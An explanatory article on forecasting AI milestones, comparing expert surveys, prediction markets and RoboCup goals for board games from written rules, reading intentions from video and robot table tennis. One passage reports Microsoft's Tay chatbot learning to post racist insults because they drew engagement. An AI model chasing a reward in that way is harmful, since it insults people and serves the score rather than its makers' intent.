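# Forecasting AI milestones by task: learning board games from written rules, reading intentions from video, and playing sport

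## What is an AI milestone forecast, and what would make one right?

An AI milestone forecast is a prediction that machines will be able to do a particular task, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, by a particular time. For decades the best-known tasks were board games. Computers overtook the best human players of checkers and chess in the 1990s. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, who had 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. Google wrote afterwards that the score surprised everyone, including the program's makers.

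Two games into AlphaGo's match against a Go champion, journalists were already asking what would come next. In the Los Angeles Times' *After Google's AlphaGo program beats Go champion, what's next for AI?*, Murray Campbell, who had helped IBM build the chess computer Deep Blue, said the era of testing AI with board games was over. He said it had lasted so long because a game has a clear winner and there is always a human to compare the machine with. Most of what people do has no such clear result, so anyone who wants to forecast when a machine will do it has to decide first how to measure success.

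The first of three tasks is learning a board game from its written rules. Someone buys a game that came out last month and gives a machine the rulebook, a dozen pages of ordinary English with a few diagrams. The machine has had no exposure to the game. It has to work out which moves the rules permit and what counts as winning, and then play against the buyer.

*MMToM-QA* (2024) is a set of test questions about what people in videos want and believe. In one, a silent clip shows a man called Mark walking towards the seventh cabinet in a kitchen. The task is to decide whether he is more likely to want a water glass or a cupcake, supposing he thinks there is no water glass in the cabinet. The cupcake is more likely, because people don't look for a glass where they expect to find none.

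The last task is a table tennis match between a robot arm and a trained player. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) describes such matches, which the company held in April 2025 between its robot Ace and seven human players. The matches followed the international federation's rules and had licensed umpires.

### Three techniques behind the machines

In tree search, a program tries possible moves in a model of the game, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those, and plays the move that leads to the best results. Go has far too many sequences of moves to search them all, so AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions whose settings a computer adjusts until they fit the data. One network proposed the few moves worth considering, and the other estimated who would win from a given position, so the program didn't have to play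 the game out to the end (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*).

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and adjusts itself so that rewarded behaviour becomes more common. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts from 30 million of their moves, then improved by playing thousands of games against itself. A robot can practise the same way in a computer simulation, which is how Sony AI trained Ace.

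A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time. Many LLMs now also accept images or video, so a person could give one the rulebook or the clip of Mark and ask about it.

### A date, a probability or an order

On 30 March 2016, two weeks after the Go match in Seoul, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts asked the public for concrete tasks that AI could not yet do, to use in a survey of AI researchers. In her request, *Concrete AI tasks bleg* (Grace, 2016), she remarked that beating a top Go player in a five-game match would have been a good example until recently. She was collecting milestones, which are tasks stated precisely enough that one can say whether, and when, a machine has done them. "A program will answer nine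 in ten of the questions in a named test correctly" is precise enough, but "Machines will understand people" is too vague. A forecast's resolution criteria are the conditions, fixed in advance, that determine whether and when the milestone has been reached.

The least a forecaster can claim about a set of milestones is the order in which they will be reached. When the Los Angeles Times asked Tuomas Sandholm, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, what came after Go, he named poker and other games in which players cannot see everything, and he gave no year. Researchers and commentators have published whole lists of this sort. A forecast order is right if the milestones are reached in that order, even if each one arrives twenty years later than the forecaster expected. If the second arrives a week before the first, the forecast is wrong, however well the forecaster judged the general pace.

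A forecast date is usually shorthand for a range of dates. *When will robots win a game of association football (soccer)* (2023) is an example from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions. In October 2024, the median answer, from only nine people, was August 2048, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2039 to 2063. If robots beat professional footballers in 2041, the median date will have been seven years off, but the forecast as a whole will still look reasonable because 2041 falls within that range.

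A forecaster can also fix the date and give a probability. In December 2015 a Metaculus user, Adrian (2015), asked such a question about Go in *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*. The site's forecasters gave it a 90% chance, and it resolved as "yes" on 15 March 2016, the last day of the Lee match. One "yes" can't show that 90% was the right probability, since a forecast of 60% would also have favoured "yes". Judging probabilities takes many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. A fixed deadline can also make a near miss score badly. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give the example of an event that someone expected by 7 July and that happened on 14 July. A confident forecast would get a bad score, although most people would call it close. Their remedy is to collect several pairs of dates and probabilities from each person and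 fit a curve through them, which gives a probability for every date.

Such a curve makes dates and probabilities interchangeable in principle, but people answer the two kinds of question differently. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016. They asked some for the year by which an event had a given probability, and others for the probability of the event by a given year, and the answers did not match. Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and also asked when machines would outperform humans at every task. The 50% point was 17 years away among people who named years, and 34 years away among people who named probabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so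 they give both equal weight.

AlphaGo was a decade early by some people's guesses and roughly on time by others', which shows how loosely people use dates when nobody has written the forecast down. Silver and Hassabis wrote in January 2016 that experts had expected a program that could beat an elite professional to take at least another ten years. Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published just before the Lee match, knew of no rigorous survey behind that figure. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, had told Brundage the year before that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and estimated four years, which was off by about one year.

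### Whom the machine has to match

A milestone also needs a standard of performance. The standards in use differ widely, even among tasks that could all be called "human-level". AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), the list that came out of Grace's survey, includes playing a random computer game about as well as a novice, folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee, outperforming professional game testers on Atari games, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres.

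The three tasks at the start need different standards. A board game that came out last month has no experts until people have practised it, so the natural comparison is with someone else who has just read the rules. For guessing what Mark wants, the obvious standard is an ordinary adult. Table tennis has many levels of skill, and the words for them are ambiguous. In the research on Sony's robot, "elite players" meant people with more than ten years of active play who trained for around 20 hours a week, and the researchers counted professionals separately. A reader of heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* might well picture Olympic medallists instead.

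It is unclear how much the choice of bar affects the date, and the answer probably varies by task. In Go it mattered little. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, in October 2015, and Lee, one of the best players alive, five months later. Brundage pointed to DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. More hardware alone raised it from amateur to professional level, from about 2200 to well over 3000 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. He suggested that humans may occupy a fairly narrow band in the range of possible skill, so that a program which reaches the bottom of the band soon passes the top. If the same holds for tasks in which a machine needs a body, the exact bar will matter little, but otherwise a machine may beat a club player many years before it beats the Olympic champion.

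### Feasible or demonstrated

Researchers who answer a survey are often predicting when a task will become feasible, rather than when someone will do it. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to", and told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues instead asked when someone would have achieved the milestone and made it public.

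A task can become feasible long before anyone demonstrates it, because a laboratory that could build a robot to win a city race may prefer to spend its money on something else. A public demonstration proves that a task was feasible, but the absence of one proves very little, since perhaps nobody tried. A forecast of "feasible by 2025" can therefore be confirmed but hardly ever refuted, which makes it a poor basis for a track record. Requiring a demonstration fixes this, but it makes the forecast partly about budgets and about who finds the task interesting.

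Go had this problem too. According to Brundage, specialists in game AI who met about a year before AlphaGo's success became public generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar organization could speed up progress. By the surveys' definition, beating a professional may therefore have been feasible well before anyone did it. AlphaGo played Fan Hui in private on 5–9 October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. A prediction of "before the end of 2015" is true if judged by the date of the match but false if judged by the date of the announcement. Adrian posted the Metaculus question on 22 December 2015, when almost nobody knew that a program had already beaten a professional.

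### What help the machine may have

Whether human help counts as cheating depends on which ability the milestone is supposed to test. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has pointed out that Lee Sedol looked at the board with his own eyes, while people fed AlphaGo his moves and placed its stones. Few would take the victory away for that, since placing stones isn't what makes Go hard. But most of the difficulty of table tennis is in moving the racket to the right place, so a match would be pointless if a human operator did that for the machine.

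Many cases are less clear. Ace follows the ball with nine ordinary cameras and three sensors that register only changes in the image. Science Japan reports that the nine cameras stand around the table, whereas a human opponent sees the ball from only one side of the net. This difference matters a good deal to someone asking whether a robot could walk into a sports hall and play, but not to someone asking only whether a machine can control a racket at the speed of the game.

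The other two tasks raise similar problems. Questions in *MMToM-QA* can come with a written list of what each cupboard contains and a written account of what the person does, which is much more information than a silent clip provides. For board games, a commenter in the March 2016 forum thread *After Go, what games should be next for DeepMind?* wished for a machine that would take the "formally specified ruleset" of any game, train for a while, and become a world-class player. Giving the machine a formal ruleset means somebody has already read the rulebook and turned it into code. Training also matters, because a machine that plays a million practice games after reading the rules has done something different from a family that starts playing straight away.

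Good resolution criteria settle such points beforehand, but it is hard to think of them all. *Will an autonomous robot beat an Olympic champion at table tennis*, a market on Manifold, a prediction site where people bet play money, gave a 24% chance that this would happen before 2028. Its criteria require an active player who has won an Olympic gold medal, a standard match under professional rules, and a robot that tracks the ball and moves the paddle without remote control by a human. They don't specify whether the robot may use cameras placed around the table. The market can also resolve to "yes" if there is official recognition that a robot has beaten an Olympic champion in a documented match. In that case the champion apparently need not be active, so people could disagree about whether a win over someone who retired twenty years ago counts.

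Go is again the clearest example of a milestone with two reasonable readings that give opposite results. Suppose the milestone is "a machine defeats the best human Go players". The plain reading sets no limit on training, and AlphaGo met it in March 2016 by beating Lee Sedol. But AI Impacts also wrote a stricter version, in which the machine may train on only as many games as the best players have played. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life, while AlphaGo had played about a hundred million against itself, roughly 2,000 times as many, so it failed the strict version. The plain version tests how strong the program is and the strict one tests how efficiently it learns, and both are worth knowing. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the strict version in May and June 2016. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that a machine would meet it within 17.6 years, or by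 around 2034.

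## In what order did commentators expect these abilities to arrive?

Sport was the first of the three abilities to get a date. In 1997, just over three months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, 40 teams of robotics researchers met in Nagoya, Japan, for the first RoboCup, a football tournament for robots. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they announced the goal of having a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots beat the most recent World Cup winner by the middle of the 21st century, under the official rules of FIFA, football's world governing body.

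This milestone was unusually well specified. It defined the opponent, the rules and the kind of machine, and excluded a robot that a human steers with a joystick. The date was vaguer, since "the middle of the 21st century" could mean anything from about 2040 to 2060, but it soon became more precise. Scientific American's *Human-Free Kick*, on the 2002 tournament, quotes Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, then president of the RoboCup Federation, who put the goal at 2050. FIFA's rules also leave a gap, because they were written for human players. A 2016 article in The Conversation raises the questions of how much damage a player may take when a robot collides with a human, and whether a robot may foul back.

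RoboCup's 50-year goal may not have been a forecast, since people set goals that they don't expect to reach. RoboCup proposes it as a grand challenge and concedes that it may sound overly ambitious. RoboCup's *Pushing the State-Of-The-Art* calls it a "landmark project", meaning that success would be a major achievement for the field even though a robot footballer has little economic value. But RoboCup's *Media* page treats the date as a reasonable projection and argues from historical parallels that 50 years is enough. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and Apollo 11 landed on the moon in 1969. By RoboCup's dating, 50 years separate the early computer ENIAC from Deep Blue's win. The discovery of DNA's structure dates from 1953 and the human genome sequence from 2001.

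This is a weak argument. The first interval is 66 years, and adding that to 1997 gives 2063 rather than 2050. More seriously, all the examples are successes picked out afterwards, and a list of stalled projects would support the opposite conclusion just as well. The 2050 date shows what the organisers were prepared to aim for, and that they placed football about half a century after chess. The few Metaculus forecasters who answered the football question may have started from RoboCup's date.

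The tournament's results are also hard to extrapolate from, because the organisers make the conditions more difficult every year. In 2015 they replaced the green carpet with artificial turf and made the ball and the goalposts white. According to the article in The Conversation, the robots can therefore look less capable than they did the year before.

### Candidates for the next game after Go

In March 2016, just after AlphaGo's match, the people quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *With AI having beaten humans in board games, what's next?* (2016) had different ideas about what would come next. Sandholm chose poker. He said that "we" had the world's best program for two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em, but that it was still no better than the top dozen or so humans. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the next step could be a machine that learns to play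 any game and beats world champions at it. He also mentioned the school science tests that his institute was giving to computers. Thomas Johnson, founder of a start-up that puts AI into toys, expected programs to move into open environments, where nobody supplies all the rules at the start.

Etzioni's suggestion is the closest of these to learning a board game from its written rules. It sets a much higher standard in one respect, because the machine has to beat world champions rather than another beginner. But he doesn't say whether the machine would read the rules or a programmer would enter them, which greatly affects the difficulty. He also gives no year.

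Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, seemed to favour StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time on a map they can only partly see. Within days, people disagreed about how firmly he favoured it. In the thread *After Go, what games should be next for DeepMind?* on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI, one reader reported that he had announced a StarCraft program. Another had found an interview in which he named the game as a possibility but said explicitly that DeepMind might not pursue it.

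Other people in that thread asked for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can betray them. One of them wrote that almost any game a program can play against itself would probably work, except games like Pictionary, where one player draws and another guesses, because success depends on how a human in particular will interpret the drawing. If that is right, games that depend on other people's minds should come later than games like Go. A second commenter disagreed, arguing that a program could simply draw whatever people were most likely to recognise. Someone also half-seriously proposed a game in which small robots with arms collect dirty socks and plates from the proposer's house.

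An older LessWrong thread, *Discussion of concrete near-to-middle term trends in AI*, from about February 2015, is more useful as a forecast because it has a time limit. It opens with one person's predictions for the next five to ten years. They expected tremendous advances in computer vision, and thought programmers would find it easy to build specialised tools, such as one that spots activity associated with crime in a video. They also expected robotics to advance rapidly, largely because of better vision, which implies that machines would learn to see before they learned to handle things. In the replies, the same person added that machines would probably beat the best human players at Go.

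Readers replied to that post about a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and they agreed on little. One predicted that there would be no robot butlers or maids within ten years, and that systems that try to work out what a user wants would remain "annoying and not very useful". Another called machine vision very nearly a solved problem. A reader who commented on Go thought programs were still very far from world champion level and were not assured of reaching it.

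In the summer of 2017, an article in IEEE Intelligent Systems proposed Dungeons & Dragons as a true challenge for the next decade. Players work from long written rulebooks and spend most of their time talking, so a machine that played well would need some ability both to learn from written rules and to read intentions. As a forecast, the proposal is even looser than RoboCup's.

### How the suggestions became survey questions

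In AI Magazine in 2012, Sam Adams, Ben Goertzel and their co-authors mapped a landscape of human-level AI, with scenarios such as learning to play unfamiliar video games as milestones. When Grace (2016) asked for tasks, she wanted narrower ones, close enough to existing projects for a researcher to think clearly about them. She therefore preferred a five-kilometre race to an interpretive dance contest, which would need a broader mix of skills.

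Some of the tasks that readers sent in were very close to the abilities considered here. One reader suggested that a machine should work out a game's rules only by watching legal play, for example learning Hearts well enough to beat someone who plays every week with friends. Another suggested giving a machine a set of rules in ordinary language and asking whether somebody had followed them. A harder version was to find actions that obey the rules but achieve something outside their spirit, as good board game players do.

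Commentators also suggested tasks involving people and video. One was to describe an arbitrary YouTube video well enough that a human reader would probably accept the description as accurate, or as possibly written by a human. Another was to win at Diplomacy against a mix of humans and copies of the program, which the proposer meant to test how well a machine models other agents and their models of it. A third was to predict where an opponent in a strategy game had hidden units by reasoning about what the opponent ought to be doing.

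None of these suggestions came with a date, and none is on the final list of 32 tasks that AI Impacts compiled. Other tasks on that list, such as producing speech that passes for a voice actor's and writing a best-selling novel, closely resemble readers' proposals, so the call did influence the survey. It is a pity that the suggestions about written rules and reading intentions were left out, since they would have produced the only expert forecasts of their kind.

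Several of Grace's own examples changed between her request and the survey. The race over rough terrain became a race through city streets. Instead of watching a human play a computer game about five times, the machine had to play it for less than ten minutes. The draft held the StarCraft program to a human-like limit on moves per second. The final version dropped this limit, although people in the LessWrong thread expected clicking speed to give software an unfair advantage.

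### What researchers expected in 2016

To get their 352 answers, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Each of the 32 tasks went to a random subset of the respondents, between 24 and 52 people. The researchers averaged the respondents' probability curves and took the point at which the average reached 50%. They report that point in years from 2016. Five of the tasks are near enough to the three abilities to be worth quoting, with dates counted here from the middle of 2016:

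- "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players": 3 years, or mid-2019 (39 respondents). In Angry Birds the player knocks down towers of blocks with a catapult.
- "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", where the program receives "a video of the screen": 6 years, or mid-2022 (24 respondents).
- "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", on "non-specialized robotics hardware": 8.4 years, or late 2024 (35 respondents).
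- "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", with "a bipedal robot body": 11.8 years, or early 2028 (28 respondents).
- "Play a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones", at the level of "a human novice" after "less than 10 minutes of game time": 12.4 years, or late 2028 (44 respondents). The system may train on other games first.

Surprisingly, researchers expected a robot to outrun the best human runners slightly before a program could match a beginner at an unfamiliar computer game. They thought games were easy for machines only when the amount of practice was unlimited.

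We should be careful with this order, though, because it combines answers from different small groups, each of which considered its task separately. Nobody ranked the five tasks. The ranges are also very wide. Zhang and colleagues later published the full spread of the 2016 answers, averaged in the same way. The middle half of the StarCraft forecast runs from late 2018 to 2033, and that for LEGO from the start of 2019 to 2034, so the two forecasts are practically the same. They put StarCraft only slightly ahead of LEGO, and the opposite order would not mean that the researchers had been badly wrong. Angry Birds stands out more clearly, with a middle half that ends in 2023.

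None of the five tasks closely matches learning a board game from its rulebook. The novice-level task gives the machine ten minutes of play and no rules to read, so it tests how quickly a machine can learn by trying. The LEGO task does involve following instructions, but the machine has to carry them out with physical hands. Such details can change a forecast considerably. Grace and colleagues also asked when a machine would outperform novices at half of the games for the Atari console after 20 minutes of play, and the answer was 6.6 years. The forecast for the novice-level task, which covers any computer game and allows half the practice time, was nearly six years longer. I don't see how to turn these two figures into a date for learning a board game from its rulebook.

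### How the later rounds moved the dates

In their late 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues kept Angry Birds and LEGO but left out StarCraft, the race and the novice-level task. They had 296 usable responses, with an average of 36.5 forecasts per task.

The forecast date for Angry Birds slipped by about two years, from mid-2019 to late 2021. The surveys were more than three years apart, so the milestone was only about one year closer in the second. Some of the delay may come from the 2019 survey's stricter standard of public achievement. Eight people answered the Angry Birds question in both surveys, and their combined date moved slightly earlier, but that is too small a group to support a conclusion.

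Between the two surveys, the forecast date for LEGO moved later under one method of combining the answers and earlier under another. The 2016 method averages everyone's probabilities year by year, and it moves the date from late 2024 to late 2026. Zhang and colleagues preferred to take the medians of the two numbers that describe each respondent's curve and draw a single curve from them, because there is evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts and because outliers affect it less. Their method moves the date from 2035 to 2028. The two methods' dates for the 2016 survey differ by more than ten years, which is more than the date moved between surveys under either method.

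It is unclear whether researchers became more optimistic about the LEGO task between 2016 and 2019. Zhang and colleagues say they did, arguing that a public achievement can't come before the task is feasible, so an earlier date in 2019 must reflect a real change of mind. That argument assumes the task stayed the same, but the 2019 version was easier because it allowed specialized robotics hardware, which the 2016 version did not. Their own tests also found no statistically significant difference between the two LEGO forecasts.

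The 2019 survey added one relevant task, in which an autonomous robot assembles an IKEA chair from the standard manual faster than the median human. The 50% date was the start of 2027 by the older method and late 2028 by the newer one.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys returned to the original 32 tasks, with only minor edits, and to the question of feasibility, so they included all five tasks again. In 2023 each task received around 250 estimates, so the results depend much less on a few individuals than those of 2016. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023 the expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. On average they moved one year earlier. Since a year had also passed, the expected date for the average task was two years closer in 2023 than in 2022.

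The 2023 results give at least an upper limit for the five tasks here. Grace and colleagues list six tasks that researchers expected to take more than ten years, including wiring a new house and proving publishable theorems, and none of the five is among them. So in October 2023 researchers gave each of the five at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033. That fits the 2016 dates for the race and the novice-level game, but it also fits a delay of several years. Grace and colleagues kept every old task in the survey, whether or not they thought a machine had already done it, so a date in the future doesn't show that no machine had done the task yet.

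### The ability that hardly anyone forecast

There was no good forecast for inferring intentions and beliefs from video. The 2016 survey has one task about understanding a filmed scene, with a median of 11.6 years, but it concerns the shape of the scene and doesn't require inferring anyone's intentions. The machine sees a short video, perhaps of a walk through a house, and has to produce a realistic video of the same house from a different path. The nearest task about people is telephone banking, at 8.2 years. A good operator has to work out what a caller wants, but the caller usually says so. The 2019 survey added no closer task.

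*AI Headlines*, an undated web page, comes nearest to a dated forecast. It attaches years to a series of AI competitions and datasets, apparently to predict when machines will master each kind of task. It lists video understanding for 2018, social interaction for 2027, and intentions for 2030. But the entry for intentions falls under fluent conversation and links to a competition for dialogue systems, so it concerns what a speaker means rather than what a silent person in a video is trying to do. The page gives no date for reading intentions from video.

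A machine that infers intentions from video needs both abilities, so one possible estimate is the later of the two dates, 2030. That could be too late or too early, because a person's movements may reveal a goal more or less clearly than conversation does.

### The lists side by side

None of these commentators ranks all three abilities. The surveys cover games and robots but not intentions, *AI Headlines* covers video and intentions but not sport, and RoboCup deals only with football. The table lists games first, then video and intentions, then physical tasks. Two dates in one entry come from the two ways of combining the same answers.

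| Source | Year | Task | Expected date or rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times (Sandholm) | 2016 | Poker | Next after Go |
| Los Angeles Times (Etzioni) | 2016 | Any game, at world champion level | Possibly next after Go |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | New levels of Angry Birds | Mid-2019 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Angry Birds, achieved publicly | Late 2021 or late 2022 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | StarCraft 2 against the best players | Mid-2022 |
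| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Random computer game at novice level | Late 2028 |
| IEEE Intelligent Systems | 2017 | Dungeons & Dragons | A challenge for the next decade |
| *Discussion of concrete near-to-middle term trends in AI* | 2015 | Spotting crime-related activity in video | 2020 to 2025 |
| *AI Headlines* | Undated | Video understanding | 2018 |
| *AI Headlines* | Undated | Intentions in conversation | 2030 |
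| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Any LEGO set, non-specialized hardware | Late 2024 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Any LEGO set, specialized hardware, achieved publicly | Late 2026 or mid-2028 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | IKEA chair from the manual | Start of 2027 or late 2028 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 5 km race on two legs | Early 2028 |
| RoboCup | 1997 | Football against the World Cup winners | Mid-21st century |

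The table supports almost any order, depending on which task represents each ability. If StarCraft represents games and the race represents sport, games come first by more than five years. If the novice-level task represents games instead, which better reflects learning something new, the two arrive in the same year, with sport marginally ahead. If football represents sport, sport comes last by about twenty years. Reading intentions falls somewhere between the race and the football match, but the only evidence for this is one web page about conversation.

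## Why were some tasks expected to be harder than others?

Most people who ranked these tasks gave little reasoning for their order. But some well-known arguments about what makes a task hard for a machine lead to different orders for the three abilities.

### The number of possible moves

One argument was based on the number of possible move sequences. White can open a chess game in 20 ways and Black can reply in 20, which makes 400 sequences. On the standard Go board the first player has 361 choices and the second has 360, which makes 129,960, and the gap between the two games widens with every move. Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) reports in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that it examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves (turns by one player). The same approach would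 have achieved almost nothing in Go, so it was reasonable to expect that computers would master Go much later than chess, which is what happened.

The number of possible move sequences measures a game's difficulty only for a program that has to examine a large share of them. Deep Blue evaluated unfinished positions with a formula from IBM's engineers, while AlphaGo used a neural network. Such a network can also evaluate positions that were not in its training data, if they resemble ones that were. Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the ability to "generalize, capture the essence" in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Once a network can do this, the size of the game matters much less. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero beat the best earlier programs at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), although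 these games differ enormously in size.

Counting the possible options gives strange results outside games. The question about Mark and the cupboard has two possible answers, while a table tennis player can place and angle the racket in infinitely many ways. By this count, reading intentions is easiest, board games are next and sport is hardest. Few people would accept that understanding Mark is easier than chess. The hard part is knowing what the clip shows and how people behave, which the count leaves out. We could try to count all the goals and beliefs Mark might have, but it is unclear where one goal ends and the next begins.

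### Simulators and scores

The difference may be whether a machine can practise the task. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo, studied no human games. It started from the rules and played against itself, at first with random moves, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It could learn this way because the rules of Go determine exactly which position follows each move, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. The result is also easy to score. At chess, AlphaZero received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A program that plays against a copy of itself also always has an equally strong opponent, so even a small improvement affects the results.

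Few tasks have both an accurate simulator and a score that rewards the right behaviour. Chelsea Finn, who was working on robot arms at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that the successes had all come from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A robot arm can learn basic physics in simulation, but simulations miss details of how surfaces touch, so a robot learning to screw on a bottle cap also has to practise with real bottles. A bad score can do as much damage as a bad simulator. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington gave the example of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to engage people. He said Tay learned to post racist insults because they drew the most engagement. Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

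If tasks are easier when a machine can practise in a simulator and check its results, board games should be the easiest of the three, sport harder and reading intentions the hardest. Table tennis has a clear score, and the flight of the ball is fairly easy to simulate, though its contact with the racket is harder. There is no good simulator of a person, and nothing in a video of someone in a kitchen shows whether a guess about what they want is right. Board games are the easiest only if the machine can turn the written rules into a simulator, a step that programmers did for AlphaZero.

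The argument is convincing for programs that learn by trial and error, but much less so for others. An LLM can learn a great deal from text without a simulator or a game score. Even for game programs, the condition is a little too strict. DeepMind's later program MuZero reached superhuman level by planning its moves with a model of each game that it had learned itself, instead of the real rules. But it did practise on the actual games, so being able to play many practice games easily seems to matter more than knowing the rules exactly.

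### Recorded human behaviour

A machine that can't easily practise a task may still be able to imitate people, if enough of their behaviour has been recorded. Collecting recordings used to take a lot of work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon recorded hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers for Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recognition program. Moravec writes that they enticed the volunteers with pizza and ice cream. LLM developers have far more data, because people have already written so much for their own purposes.

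Training on human data favours tasks that people do in writing. Learning a board game from its rules should therefore come first, because rulebooks and strategy guides exist for thousands of games. Reading intentions should come second. There is plenty of video and of text explaining why people did things, but a clip of a man opening a cupboard rarely comes with a record of what he was looking for. Sport should come last, since match footage shows how a player's arm moved but not the forces that moved it, and a robot's arm is built differently from a player's. A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology similarly argues that video game competitions produce more data than physical sport and make every variable available to the program.

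AlphaGo Zero complicates this argument, because it did better without human games than its predecessor did with them. Recordings therefore matter mainly where self-play is impossible, and even there they aren't always enough. IBM's Watson, a program that searched documents for answers, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Medicine also has a huge literature, but according to Quanta Magazine, a descendant of Watson was struggling to design personalised cancer treatments in 2017. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought the quiz questions were easier because they needed less common sense.

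The amount of data needed also depends on the learner. Brooks points out that a two-year-old who has seen a single drawing of a giraffe can recognise giraffes from then on. A ranking of tasks based on data therefore applies to the learning methods of the time, and a method that needed fewer examples could change the order.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the claim that what is easy for people, such as moving and seeing, is hard for machines, and the reverse. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) describes the surprising results behind this claim. By 1965, programs could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford connected computers to cameras and robot arms. The reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs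 took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, computers at Carnegie Mellon could play grandmaster chess if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

Moravec explains the difference by evolution. Our ancestors depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. We don't notice these skills because everybody has them. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we aren't good at it in absolute terms, but nothing did it better before computers. On this view, chess seemed to require the highest intelligence because people are bad at it.

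Moravec also tried to quantify this. He estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion. He rated Deep Blue's chess hardware at about 3 trillion, or a thirtieth of a brain. Since Deep Blue roughly matched Kasparov, he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about a thirtieth, and he took this as support for the whole estimate. This reasoning is close to circular, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency and a thirtieth is the figure that makes the two estimates agree.

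Moravec's 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers' abilities are a rising flood, which he expected to cover the peaks within half a century, or by about 2048. On this view, board games come first, and sport and reading intentions come much later, at roughly the same time. His 1991 essay separates the last two slightly. He expected robots to handle most objects by 2000–2010, but not to know instinctively whether an animal facing them was a threat until 2020–2030.

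Language is a problem for the evolutionary explanation. No other animal has anything like it, so it ought to be recent and therefore easy for computers, like chess. But early attempts to translate Russian by computer had already disappointed people by 1960. Moravec could reply that language relies on much older knowledge of the world, but most reasoning does too, so reasoning should then be hard as well.

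An engineer might not build a skill the way it evolved. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) objects to the argument from animal brains in Moravec's earlier paper, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, on the grounds that some designs are open to an engineer but not to evolution. If so, the age of human vision shows how good our version is, but not how long a different version would take to build.

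### Has anyone tested the paradox?

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody has properly tested the paradox, which holds that tasks easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa. A proper test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, and plot the results. Researchers instead ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and seldom discuss tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

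Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 of each kind: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Across all 400, a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. If we drop the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other. The paradox then appears to hold perfectly, but only because of how we selected the tasks.

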